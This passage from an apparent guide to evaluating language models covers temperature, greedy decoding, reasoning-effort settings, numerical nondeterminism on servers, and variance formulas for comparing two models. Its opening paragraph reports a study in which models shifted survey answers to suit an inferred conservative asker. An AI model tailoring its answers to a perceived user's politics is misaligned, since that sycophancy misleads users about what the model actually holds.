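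Temperature mattered much less in a study of political bias. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 multiple-choice survey questions, with the person asking described as a progressive Democrat, as a conservative Republican, or not at all. The models shifted their answers much further to suit the conservative than to suit the progressive. The difference between the two shifts averaged 0.150 over four runs at temperature 1 and 0.161 in one run at temperature 0, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures distance from the answers of Democratic-leaning Americans. All six models shifted further for the conservative at both temperatures.

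That result is reassuring for large effects. In most cases a model chose the same letter in all four runs at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature could change little. Finer comparisons were less reliable. GPT-5 had the largest difference at temperature 1 and DeepSeek-R1 the second largest, but their order reversed at temperature 0.

GPT-5 may not have run at temperature zero. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found that OpenAI's service rejects a temperature setting for the GPT-5 family. Törnberg and Schimmel sent their requests through a gateway, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, and the gateway may have removed the setting. If it did, GPT-5's change from 0.220 to 0.203 would just be the difference between two sets of samples.

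Neither experiment gave the models passages to search. Facet-Probe used passages at three temperatures, but its purpose was to study how much answers varied between orders, not to find the most accurate temperature. Temperature will probably matter less for the 400 questions, whose short answers come straight from a passage, than it did for Phi-4's word problems, at least if the models answer without reasoning first. The evaluator can check this by running the development questions at two or three temperatures before the main test.

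### For and against greedy decoding

Greedy decoding needs only one run of each question to get its score, although numerical differences can change a few answers even at temperature zero. Sampling adds more noise. If the 400 questions had the same mix of probabilities as the three-question example, the score from one run at temperature 1 would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, as large as the gap between A and B. Averaging five runs would reduce that to about 0.9 points but would take five times as much compute.

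Dai and Fan make a stronger argument. They asked models to count repeated symbols, and they write that when a task has exactly one correct answer, sampling "contributes variance without contributing information". But repeated sampling does contribute some information, because it can distinguish a question the model gets right 60% of the time from one it gets right 99% of the time. Greedy decoding scores both as correct, although a customer whose product samples at temperature 1 would get a wrong answer to the first question 40% of the time.

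The most practical objection to greedy decoding is that models can get stuck repeating themselves. Suppose a model has just repeated a paragraph of its reasoning and, at temperature 1, has a 70% chance of repeating it again each time. The chance of ten more repetitions in a row is then 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. At temperature 0.6, the probability of each repetition rises to 80%, and the chance of ten in a row to 11%. With greedy decoding the model never stops, because another repetition is always the most probable choice. The response reaches the output limit without an answer, and the marking script counts it as wrong, even though the model may have been able to answer correctly.

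Reasoning models are particularly prone to such loops, according to NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, a guide for users of its testing software. Their responses are also long, so a loop has more chances to start.

A greedy score may also reflect settings that hardly anyone uses. If a company leaves its product at the developer's default temperature, its customers get sampled answers. But a greedy test is the right one for a product that uses greedy decoding, perhaps to extract dates from documents.

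Greedy decoding is a sensible default for short, direct answers from a model that doesn't reason first, as long as the report describes the result as greedy accuracy. With reasoning models, there is good reason to sample and to run each item several times, because greedy decoding can get stuck in loops and bases each answer on a single chain of reasoning.

### Settings that developers recommend

The temperatures that NVIDIA lists for testing popular reasoning models are all well above zero, and each comes with a top-p of 0.95:

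| Model | Temperature | Top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.8 | 50 |
| Qwen 230B | 0.6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.6 | not given |
| NVIDIA Nemotron | 0.6 | not given |

DeepSeek and others have since released newer models, so these values may no longer apply. NVIDIA advises checking the model card, the document a developer publishes with a model.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, because Google optimised the model's reasoning for that value. It warns that lower temperatures may cause looping or worse performance. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero out of habit might therefore record errors caused by that setting.

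A recommended temperature, however, is not necessarily the best one for a particular test. In the sweep by Suau and colleagues, the ordinary version of Phi-4 was most accurate at temperature zero, while the recommended value for Phi-4 Reasoning is 0.8. The difference could come from the extra reasoning or from the task, and finding out which would require running both models on the same questions at several temperatures.

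Reasoning models also need a high output limit. NVIDIA sets it to 32,768 tokens in its example with reasoning on, compared with 1,024 in an example with reasoning off. Its software counts how many responses finished reasoning. In one sample log, 2,860 of 3,672 responses contained reasoning and all of those finished it, so the limit was high enough. The software can also remove the chain of thought before marking, which matters for the library question. A model that rejects "1931" in its reasoning and answers "1924" should get credit, but a script that searches the whole response might find "1931" first.

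### Models that don't accept a temperature

Evaluators can't always choose the temperature. Of the 205 models that Dai and Fan tested, 33 had no temperature control. These were 27 OpenAI models from the o-series and the GPT-5 family, five Anthropic models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward, and one Google model. Another 25 didn't accept a random seed.

Thirty-three out of 205 is only 16%, but the catalogue includes many older and smaller models, and the restriction is concentrated among the leading ones. The developers' documentation for recent models shows that it has continued:

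| Model | Temperature | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | Always on |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not supported while reasoning is on | Can be switched off |
| Claude Opus 5 | Default only | On by default, can be switched off at effort "high" or below |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0 or unset | Always on |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | Not covered here |

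The rows for OpenAI's models come from the company's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that option, so under this guidance requests to them should never include either parameter.

Anthropic states that Claude Opus 5, like Opus 4.7, returns an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The later Opus 5.5 always reasons, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, which does not mention any return of temperature control. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, written for Amazon's cloud customers, describes the limits on that model, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* confirms that a request to switch off its reasoning fails.

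The software developer Schmalbach reported in July 2026 that Google's guide lists temperature, top-p and top-k as deprecated, and that the two Gemini models in the table ignore them. This is easier to miss than an error, because a script that sets the temperature to zero still gets an answer and its log still records "temperature: 0". Google plans to make future model generations return an error instead.

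The same model can behave differently depending on how a request reaches it. Dai and Fan recorded that Claude Sonnet 5 rejected a temperature setting, but OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the model's sampling settings "will be ignored" in requests sent through that gateway. Dai and Fan recorded that Opus 5 ignored the setting, whereas Anthropic's documentation says that it returns an error. These differences make it difficult to count the affected models exactly, because a setting that is ignored without an error looks much like one that works.

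An evaluator can check whether the temperature setting takes effect by sending an open-ended request, such as one for a random four-digit number, 20 times at temperature zero and 20 times at temperature 1. If the numbers vary as much at zero as at 1, the setting is probably having no effect. The evaluator should then log the temperature as "requested, not applied", or leave it out.

Average results can be stable even without temperature control. Dai and Fan measured the longest sequence that each of ten models could count reliably, five times per model. For the nine models without temperature control, the standard deviation was between 0.7% and 6% of the model's usual limit. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran at temperature zero, it was 7.2%. One model is too few to show that a setting of zero makes no difference. The other nine models' individual answers varied a lot, but the measurements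 were consistent because each one combined many answers. Averaging over 400 questions makes accuracy more stable in the same way.

### Reasoning effort as a setting

Developers that removed temperature have given users a different control, reasoning effort, which usually has named levels. It can matter much more than temperature.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a short list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged one word at a time or listed all the words that fit. With greedy decoding and no reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 0.259 higher at judging than at listing on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong items. With reasoning on, the difference shrank to 0.008, which chance could easily explain. An evaluator who tested only without reasoning could have reported a weakness that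 users would not notice with reasoning on.

More reasoning doesn't always help. In the same study, it didn't improve GPT-5.1's results on another task, writing tests for computer programs. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median change of zero in how far they could count, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. But on a task of keeping track of objects, reasoning improved results severalfold. The evaluator therefore can't assume that a score at one effort level predicts the score at another well, so a short test on development questions is worth running.

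Default reasoning settings differ between models, so an evaluator can easily compare scores from different conditions by mistake. Suppose an evaluator wrote a script for Claude Opus 4.8 that doesn't mention reasoning, then changed only the model's name to test its successors. Opus 4.8 would answer without reasoning, Opus 5 would reason at "high" effort, and Opus 5.5 would reason at "medium" effort.

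Setting the effort explicitly solves only part of the problem, because the same level can mean different amounts of reasoning in different models. Anthropic changed how many tokens each level uses between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the two highest. In both cases, the company tells developers to retest the levels rather than carry over an old setting. A level such as "high" is therefore unlikely to match between models from different companies.

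A model may also have more than one control. GPT-5.6 has six effort levels, from "none" to "max", with "medium" as the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* also describes a "pro" mode that does more work on a request before returning a single answer. Users can combine this mode with any effort level, so "GPT-5.6 at medium effort" could refer to either of two set-ups unless the report also gives the mode.

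A good description of a comparison by effort can be short. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* that they gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol identical prompts, high reasoning effort and a budget of 24,000 tokens. Readers can see what the researchers held constant. The average number of tokens each model used would be more informative, since two models with the same budget can use very different amounts.

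### Comparisons that are still possible

Model developers have also restricted access to token probabilities, which used to let evaluators avoid sampling. If a model reports a probability of 60% for the correct answer to a question and 40% for the only other answer, the evaluator can calculate from a single call that the model would be right 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 69% of the time at 0.5. OpenAI tells API users to remove requests for these probabilities too, unless reasoning is off. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) tested 105 combinations of model and service, of which only 46 provided token probabilities.

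For a reasoning model, the probabilities would be less useful because they depend on the chain of thought it has already written. In the earlier example, the model might assign nearly 100% to "1931" after starting with the school passage, even though it would answer "1924" in 60% of all runs. Estimating that percentage requires repeated runs.

Without temperature control or token probabilities, an evaluator can't measure greedy accuracy, find the best temperature, or score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options. A new sampled score isn't directly comparable with a greedy score from an older paper. In the three-question example, the same model scores 67% with greedy decoding and 60% with sampling. If model A accepts a temperature of zero and model B doesn't, testing A greedily and B at its default temperature could produce a seven-point gap even if the models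 are otherwise identical.

The evaluator can compare any two models by their average accuracy over several runs per item, with each model at its developer's recommended settings. If the evaluator can switch off reasoning and then set the temperature in both models, they can also run a greedy comparison. This would measure how well the models answer directly, and their results with reasoning could be quite different.

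When reasoning can't be turned off, the fairest comparison is usually to run each model at several effort levels and plot accuracy against the average number of tokens or the average cost per question. If model A scores 88% at two cents a question and 91% at six, while model B scores 90% at three cents, neither is simply better, and a single comparison at "medium" effort would hide that. Token counts are hard to compare if the two models split text differently or have different prices per token, so cost is often more useful to a buyer.

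Tests of passage order still work with almost no changes, because they compare a model with itself. The evaluator changes only the order and keeps the effort level and every other setting the same. Sampling adds noise to both sides of the comparison, but it doesn't favour any one position.

The evaluator already plans to run each of the 400 questions with the passages in five rotated orders, which gives five sampled answers per question. Averaging their scores accounts for both passage order and the randomness of decoding, so sampling at the recommended settings requires no runs beyond the 2,000 planned per model.

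## Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so a model that gets the same prompt twice should write the same answer. This often holds on a machine that handles one request at a time, but on a busy server the answers often differ because the logits vary slightly from run to run. The variation comes from how computers round numbers and how servers share their work among users.

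### Rounding makes the order of a sum matter

A computer stores most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. If it kept three, it would store the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The amount lost to rounding depends on which numbers it adds first, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total.

Many models run in bfloat16, a format that gives each number 16 bits. Seven of those bits hold the digits after the leading 1, so there are 2⁷ = 128 equal steps between any power of two and the next. Between 16 and 32, each step is

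(32 − 16) / 128 = 0.125

A bfloat16 number in that range can be 20, 20.125 or 20.25, but nothing in between.

Suppose the logit of "1924" in the library item is the sum of 20 and four contributions of 0.05, which is exactly 20.2. Adding the first contribution to 20 gives 20.05, which rounds back to 20. The same happens when each of the other three is added, so the total is 20. Adding the four contributions together first gives 0.2, and 20 + 0.2 rounds to 20.25. If the logit of "1931" is 20.125, greedy decoding picks "1931" with the first order and "1924" with the second.

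Real programs usually keep running totals at a higher precision and round to bfloat16 less often, so a single sum rarely has an error this large. But a model with billions of parameters does billions of additions for every token, and errors in each layer carry into the next. Pape and colleagues compared models' internal results layer by layer and found that small differences built up until the top token changed, with no single layer responsible.

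### Other users' requests change the order

Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that calculate at the same time. The software that generates text normally fixes the order of its additions in advance, so a server that received exactly the same set of requests again would return exactly the same answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He's September 2025 post for Thinking Machines Lab, argues that a common explanation for changing answers, that a GPU adds numbers in whatever order its cores finish, is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

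A server saves time by processing several users' requests together as a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The fastest way to add numbers depends on the batch size. Suppose a GPU has 100 cores and each request needs a sum of 4,000 numbers. With 100 requests, each core can do one whole sum. With 20 requests, 80 cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum into five parts of 800 numbers and then adds the five subtotals. This changes the order of addition, even though each request still has the same 4,000 numbers.

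A calculation is batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Standard software usually isn't batch-invariant. Splitting each sum in the same way for every batch size fixes this, though it may leave some cores idle. Thinking Machines Lab did this for the three kinds of operation in a transformer that involve long sums, of which attention was the hardest. A server may process a long prompt in several pieces, usually choosing the number to suit its load. The lab fixed the size of the pieces instead. Its software would split 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, where ordinary software might use four of 250.

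Prefix caching, a common speed-up, can also change the order of addition. It stores a model's calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them for later prompts that begin the same way. All 400 prompts in the evaluator's test begin with the same instructions, so a server might do the calculations for those instructions on the first prompt and reuse them for the rest.

### A near tie sends the text in a new direction

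These tiny differences have no effect on the output when one token is far ahead of the others. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example from two answers to the same question, both in bfloat16. These are the probabilities at the first token where the answers differ:

| Token | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
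| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The rounding is visible in these figures. In the first answer, the gap between the logits of "know" and "have" is ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125, which is one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32. In the second answer, the two tokens have nearly equal logits. The gap between "have" and "need" is about 2.62 in both answers. The simplest explanation is that the logit of "know" fell by one step and the others did not change.

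Each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can alter everything that follows. Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With the batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were identical.

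Longer answers have more chances to diverge. Suppose rounding changes one token in 2,000 because the top candidates are nearly tied. A five-token answer would then change about 0.25% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of thought would change more than 99% of the time. A reasoning model's text is therefore likely to vary far more between runs than a direct answer such as "1924".

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose describing this variation as a temperature. They look for the temperature at which a stable local model varies as much as an online service does at temperature zero. They average this over different server conditions to get the service's "background temperature". This gives evaluators a single number for comparing services, but the number also depends on the local model. A model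 with more near ties varies more at the same temperature, so two evaluators with different local models could get different results for the same service.

### Changed text, changed answers and changed accuracy

Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both versions of that sentence are correct. Comparing the texts word for word would show a change, but grading only the birthplace might not. Even if some answers change from right to wrong, others may change from wrong to right and leave the accuracy score the same, as can also happen when passages are reordered.

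Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured variation in text and in answers separately. They ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed random seed. The table gives results for GPT-4o, now an old model, on four of the tasks. The prompts in these runs included a few solved examples, but zero-shot prompts produced a similar amount of variation.

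| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting three objects in order | 36.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Recognising humorous edits of names | 0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

On the humorous edits, GPT-4o's wording varied across the ten runs of every question, but its answer stayed the same on 95.2% of questions. In college mathematics, its answer changed on half of the questions.

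Across all the models and tasks, the best and worst of ten runs differed in accuracy by up to 15 points. The paper also gives a 72-point gap for Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics. This is the difference between the 75% of questions Mixtral got right in at least one of the ten runs and the 3% it got right in all ten, and neither figure is the score of any single run.

Atil and colleagues used these models through online services, so they could only speculate about the cause. Rounding may not be the whole explanation, since a service can also send requests to different hardware or different versions of its software. When they ran one of the five models, Llama 3 8B, on their own GPUs without any speed-ups, it gave the same results every time.

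Verma ran tests on a local machine and changed only whether prefix caching was on or off. Three models answered five sets of 200 GSM8K questions under both settings, using greedy decoding.

| Model | Texts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

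For Qwen3-8B, almost half of the texts changed, but only about 29 of the 1,000 marks did, and those changes almost cancelled out. None of the changes in accuracy was large compared with the variation between the five sets. If marks changed at the same rate on the 400-question test, about 12 would change. Unless those changes tended to go in one direction, the score would typically move by three or four questions, a little under one percentage point. Rounding alone therefore probably wouldn't produce a two-point gap between models A and B, but it could add to other sources of noise.

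Small tests can be more sensitive to this variation. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) reports three runs of the same greedy test of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on 41 examples. One or two results changed each time, and the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.3553 to 0.3584. The researchers sensibly decided to ignore differences smaller than 0.005, but three runs are too few to show how large the variation can get.

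### When greedy decoding does repeat exactly

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that order tests and treatments for patients, gives the clearest comparison of an idle server with a busy one. To check whether their own server caused variation, the researchers gave two small open models three clinical prompts under greedy decoding, with and without a fixed seed. On an idle server, each of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting produced the same text in all 20 attempts.

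The researchers then sent one to three other requests along with each prompt, so that the server processed them together. Four of the 12 combinations now produced more than one text. When asked for the most urgent action for a patient, the smaller model wrote three versions of its answer, which recommended the same action but explained it differently. The prompt that asked for one laboratory value from a patient's note never produced a second version in either model.

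That prompt is the most similar to the 400 questions, so short answers like these might change very little under load, at least if the model doesn't reason first. But one prompt and two models are weak evidence for how a different model would behave with five passages, some of which may be misleading.

Changing the batch size doesn't always change the output. In one test by Verma, Qwen3-8B answered the same prompt alone and in four different batches. Only the text from the batch of eight differed, starting at token 58. When Verma repeated the comparison five times, all the texts were the same.

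### Precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested how much results depend on hardware by running the same greedy test in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They repeated all 12 at three levels of precision: bfloat16, FP16 (which stores ten binary digits after the leading 1) and FP32 (which stores 23). Between 16 and 32, neighboring values are about 0.016 apart in FP16 and 0.000002 apart in FP32.

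The next table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, followed by the standard deviation of answer length for an average question. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones. The first model in each pair is a reasoning model.

| Benchmark and model | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points, 9,190 tokens | 5.7 points, 5,990 tokens | 0 points, 0 tokens |
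| AIME'24, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 points, 211 tokens | 0 points, 48 tokens | 0 points, 0 tokens |
| MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.0 points, 2,774 tokens | 1.1 points, 2,090 tokens | 0.1 points, 139 tokens |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 points, 53 tokens | 0.4 points, 15 tokens | 0 points, 0 tokens |

The paper's summary describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which understates the spread. For twelve scores on 30 problems to have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, the best and worst must differ by at least six problems, or 20 points. An evaluator using a different GPU could get a very different score for this model on AIME.

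But this is an extreme case. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers change the score a lot. The model also tends to get stuck repeating itself under greedy decoding, according to Pape and colleagues. Some of the variation in length and accuracy may come from answers that looped until they reached the 32,768-token limit in some configurations and finished normally in others. On MATH500, the same model's text changed at some point on 99.6% of problems in bfloat16, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only one point, or about five problems.

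In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025), higher precision made answers much more consistent, but not all identical. In FP32, this model's answers diverged on 2.2% of MATH500 problems according to the paper's main text, but on 5.8% according to an appendix table. On the hardest programming problems, the two reasoning models still diverged 24% and 30% of the time. The paper recommends FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

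### Different serving programs

Changing the serving program can change a score more than rounding does, sometimes for reasons that aren't numerical. Pape and colleagues processed one request at a time, so batching could not affect their results. The accuracies below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model with the 16.6-point difference mentioned earlier. GPQA is a set of 198 difficult science questions.

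| Serving program | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.5% | 33.3% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 33.8% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 31.3% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 31.8% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 35.9% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 27.3% |

On GSM8K, four of the programs are within 0.3 points of each other. The other two, LMDeploy and Ollama, changed the test without notifying the user. Both added a second token marking the beginning of the prompt, and removing it raised accuracy by 4.7 points in LMDeploy and 7.4 in Ollama. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, and switching that off raised accuracy by 11.7 points. Such a penalty is especially harmful in mathematics, where a solution has to reuse the same numbers.

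Evaluators can correct settings like these once they find them, but the remaining differences are harder to remove. On GPQA, the five programs other than Ollama were still up to nine questions apart, partly because LMDeploy handled exact ties between tokens differently. The transformers program always takes the tied token with the lowest number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy took whichever one its hardware reached first. Making LMDeploy follow the fixed rule lowered its GPQA score by 3.5 points, or seven questions. That doesn't mean the fixed rule is worse, since the model gave the tied tokens equal probability.

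Rerunning the test with the same program would not have revealed any of this. Within each program, this model's score on each benchmark was the same for all 12 random seeds, so an evaluator who used only LMDeploy would have seen 35.9% on GPQA every time.

The choice of program can also change which of two closely matched models scores higher. Qwen3-4B beat DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA by 2.5 points with transformers but lost by 0.5 points with LMDeploy. This was the only reversal among 20 combinations of program and benchmark, mainly because most of the models' scores were far apart.

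Changing a single component of the serving software can change a large share of the output. When Verma switched between two versions of the attention software in vLLM, 39–55% of texts changed across three models. When Verma reran Qwen3-8B with the same version, fewer than 1% changed. On 256 questions with an adequate output limit, Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with one version and 92.6% with the other. The difference is six questions, too few to show that either version is better.

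### What a random seed can fix

At temperature zero, there is no random draw for a seed to control. Atil and colleagues fixed the seed in all their runs, and the answers still changed. In the clinical study, fixing the seed didn't make any of the four unstable combinations repeatable.

With sampling, reusing a seed reproduces a run only if the probabilities are also the same. In the library example at temperature 1, the model gives "1924" a probability of 70.54% and "1931" 25.9%. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and chooses "1924" if the number is below 0.7054. If the seed produces 0.704, the answer is "1924". Now suppose rounding lowers the logit of "1924" by one bfloat16 step, from 4 to about 3.984. Its probability falls to 0.7021, so the same random number gives "1931".

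This change alters the sampled token for only about one random number in 300. But a small shift in probability can change a sampled token even when the top tokens aren't nearly tied, so a long answer has many chances to diverge even with a fixed seed.

The sampling tests by Yuan and colleagues fit this account. At a temperature of 0.7 in FP32, Qwen2.5-7B had the same average AIME accuracy in all six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. In bfloat16, the standard deviation was 0.71 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.18 with 64. The researchers attribute the extra variation to low precision. Some of it may be the normal randomness of sampling, because a fixed seed reproduces the same samples only as long as the probabilities stay the same.

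A fixed seed can also make a model look more consistent than it is. If an evaluator runs the same prompt five times with the same seed on an idle server, all five sampled answers may be identical because each run repeats the same random draw. Measuring how much sampled answers vary requires a different seed for each run.

### Comparing the remedies

The right remedy depends on what has to stay the same. Verma distinguishes between repeating the exact tokens, keeping task results within an agreed limit, and getting similar average scores. Someone investigating a software bug may need the exact tokens, while someone comparing A and B needs only a reliable average.

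| Remedy | What it keeps the same | What can still change | Cost in one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant software | The text, whatever the load | Results on other hardware or software versions | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| FP32 precision | Most texts across GPUs and batch sizes | Some long answers | About twice the memory and time |
| Fixed hardware and software, one request at a time | Often the text | Results on any other set-up | 21.9 seconds instead of 8.3 for four requests |
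| Averaging repeated runs | The average score, approximately | Individual answers, and differences between serving programs | One more full test for each repeat |

Batch-invariant software is the best choice when an evaluator runs an open model and needs identical texts. The times in the table are for 1,000 short answers from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The first version of the software took 55 seconds, but Thinking Machines Lab had not put much effort into speed, so later versions may be faster. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang has added a deterministic mode that builds on the lab's work.

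FP32 is more useful when other people will repeat the test on different GPUs. Yuan and colleagues cut its memory use by 34% with LayerCast, which stores the model's parameters in bfloat16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Neither approach corrects a hidden repetition penalty or an extra token at the start of the prompt, so the evaluator still has to check what the serving program sends to the model.

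Processing one request at a time needs no special software, but it wastes most of a GPU's capacity. In the clinical study, four requests took 2.6 times as long one after another as they did together. Switching off other speed-ups can also slow generation. When Verma disabled CUDA graphs, which let a GPU replay a prepared list of instructions, the model produced 38% fewer tokens per second. In several of the tests by Pape and colleagues, disabling CUDA graphs did not change accuracy.

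Getting identical texts for the 400 questions isn't worth much extra effort. Averaging the five sampled runs already planned for each question also reduces the effect of rounding. If A and B are open models, the evaluator should first check the serving program's default settings, then run both models with the same version of it. The same-order control will include any changes caused by server load, as long as it runs under conditions similar to the main test.

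If A and B are available only as online services, repeated runs are the only one of the four remedies that can still be used. Repeated runs can't show whether the provider has changed its hardware or software since the last test, so Pape and colleagues recommend recording the test date and treating the score as valid for that time.

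## Calculating uncertainty and comparing two models

The evaluator now has 2,000 marks for each model, from 400 items in five orderings. A model's score is the average of its marks. Different items, orderings or runs would have produced a slightly different score, and the evaluator needs to know how much the score would vary before interpreting a two-point gap between A and B.

### Variation between items, orderings and runs

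Let p_i(π) be the probability that a model answers item i correctly with its passages in ordering π, and let p_i be the average of that probability over all 120 orderings. Marks vary for three reasons:

| Component | Definition | Reason for the variation |
|---|---|---|
| V_item | Variance of p_i across items | Some items are harder than others |
| V_order | Variance of p_i(π) across orderings, averaged over items | An item is harder in some orderings |
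| V_run | Average of p_i(π) × (1 − p_i(π)) | The same prompt gets different answers |

Suppose the evaluator draws n items, gives each one K random orderings, and runs each ordering R times. Each mark is the overall average μ plus one deviation for each component:

y_ikr = μ + a_i + b_ik + e_ikr

All the marks for an item share the deviation a_i, so the score averages over only n separate values of a. It averages over nK values of b and nKR values of e. Averaging m independent values divides their variance by m, and variances of uncorrelated deviations add up, so

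Var(score) = V_item/n + V_order/(nK) + V_run/(nKR)

The square root of this is the standard error. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, and about 95% of intervals calculated this way will contain μ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a similar formula with no separate term for orderings.

For example, if V_item is 0.12, V_order is 0.025 and V_run is 0.015, they add up to 0.16, which is the variance of a single mark for a model with 80% accuracy (0.8 × 0.2). With one ordering for each of 400 items, the variance of the score is 0.16/400 = 0.0004, and the standard error is 2.0 points. With five orderings per item, the variance is (0.12 + 0.005 + 0.003)/400 = 0.00032, and the standard error is 1.8 points.

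The formula assumes that the items are independent draws from a larger population of similar questions. It also assumes that the evaluator draws orderings at random, independently for each item, and that runs of the same prompt are independent. Reusing a random seed would break the last assumption.

Questions about the same passage are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while accounting for the shared passages gave 1.34.

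The planned rotations don't quite fit the formula either, because five rotations of one shuffled list aren't independent orderings. They balance the gold passage's position better than random draws would, but average out the effects of neighbouring passages less well. The 1.8-point figure is therefore approximate for this design.

To estimate the components from real results, the evaluator can first calculate the sample variance of the five marks for each item. If four of the five are right, this variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.2. The average of these variances over all 400 items estimates V_order + V_run, and the same calculation on the same-order control estimates V_run alone. If the two results are 0.04 and 0.015, the estimate of V_order is 0.025. The variance of the 400 item averages overestimates V_item because it includes a fifth of V_order + V_run. If that variance is 0.128, the estimate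 of V_item is 0.128 − 0.04/5 = 0.12.

Without a control, the evaluator can't separate V_order from V_run. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra punctuation and rewording, and ran each version once. Changes between versions of a question accounted for about half of the variance in marks for most open models, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers call this an upper bound on the effect of the wording, since some marks might have changed even if the questions hadn't. They didn't reorder passages, so their figures can't replace a measurement of V_order.

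### A fixed gold position causes a bias

Suppose a script puts the gold passage first in every item, and the model is two points more accurate with it there than on average over all orderings. Averaging over items reduces deviations that differ from item to item, because high and low ones offset each other. It doesn't reduce a bias common to all items, so the expected score is two points too high however many items the test has.

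Adding items makes the interval narrower without moving its centre any closer to μ. If the variances stay the same as in the example, a 95% interval becomes less and less likely to contain the true average:

| Items | Standard error | Chance that the interval contains μ |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.0 points | 83% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 point | 48% |
| 6,400 | 0.5 points | 2% |

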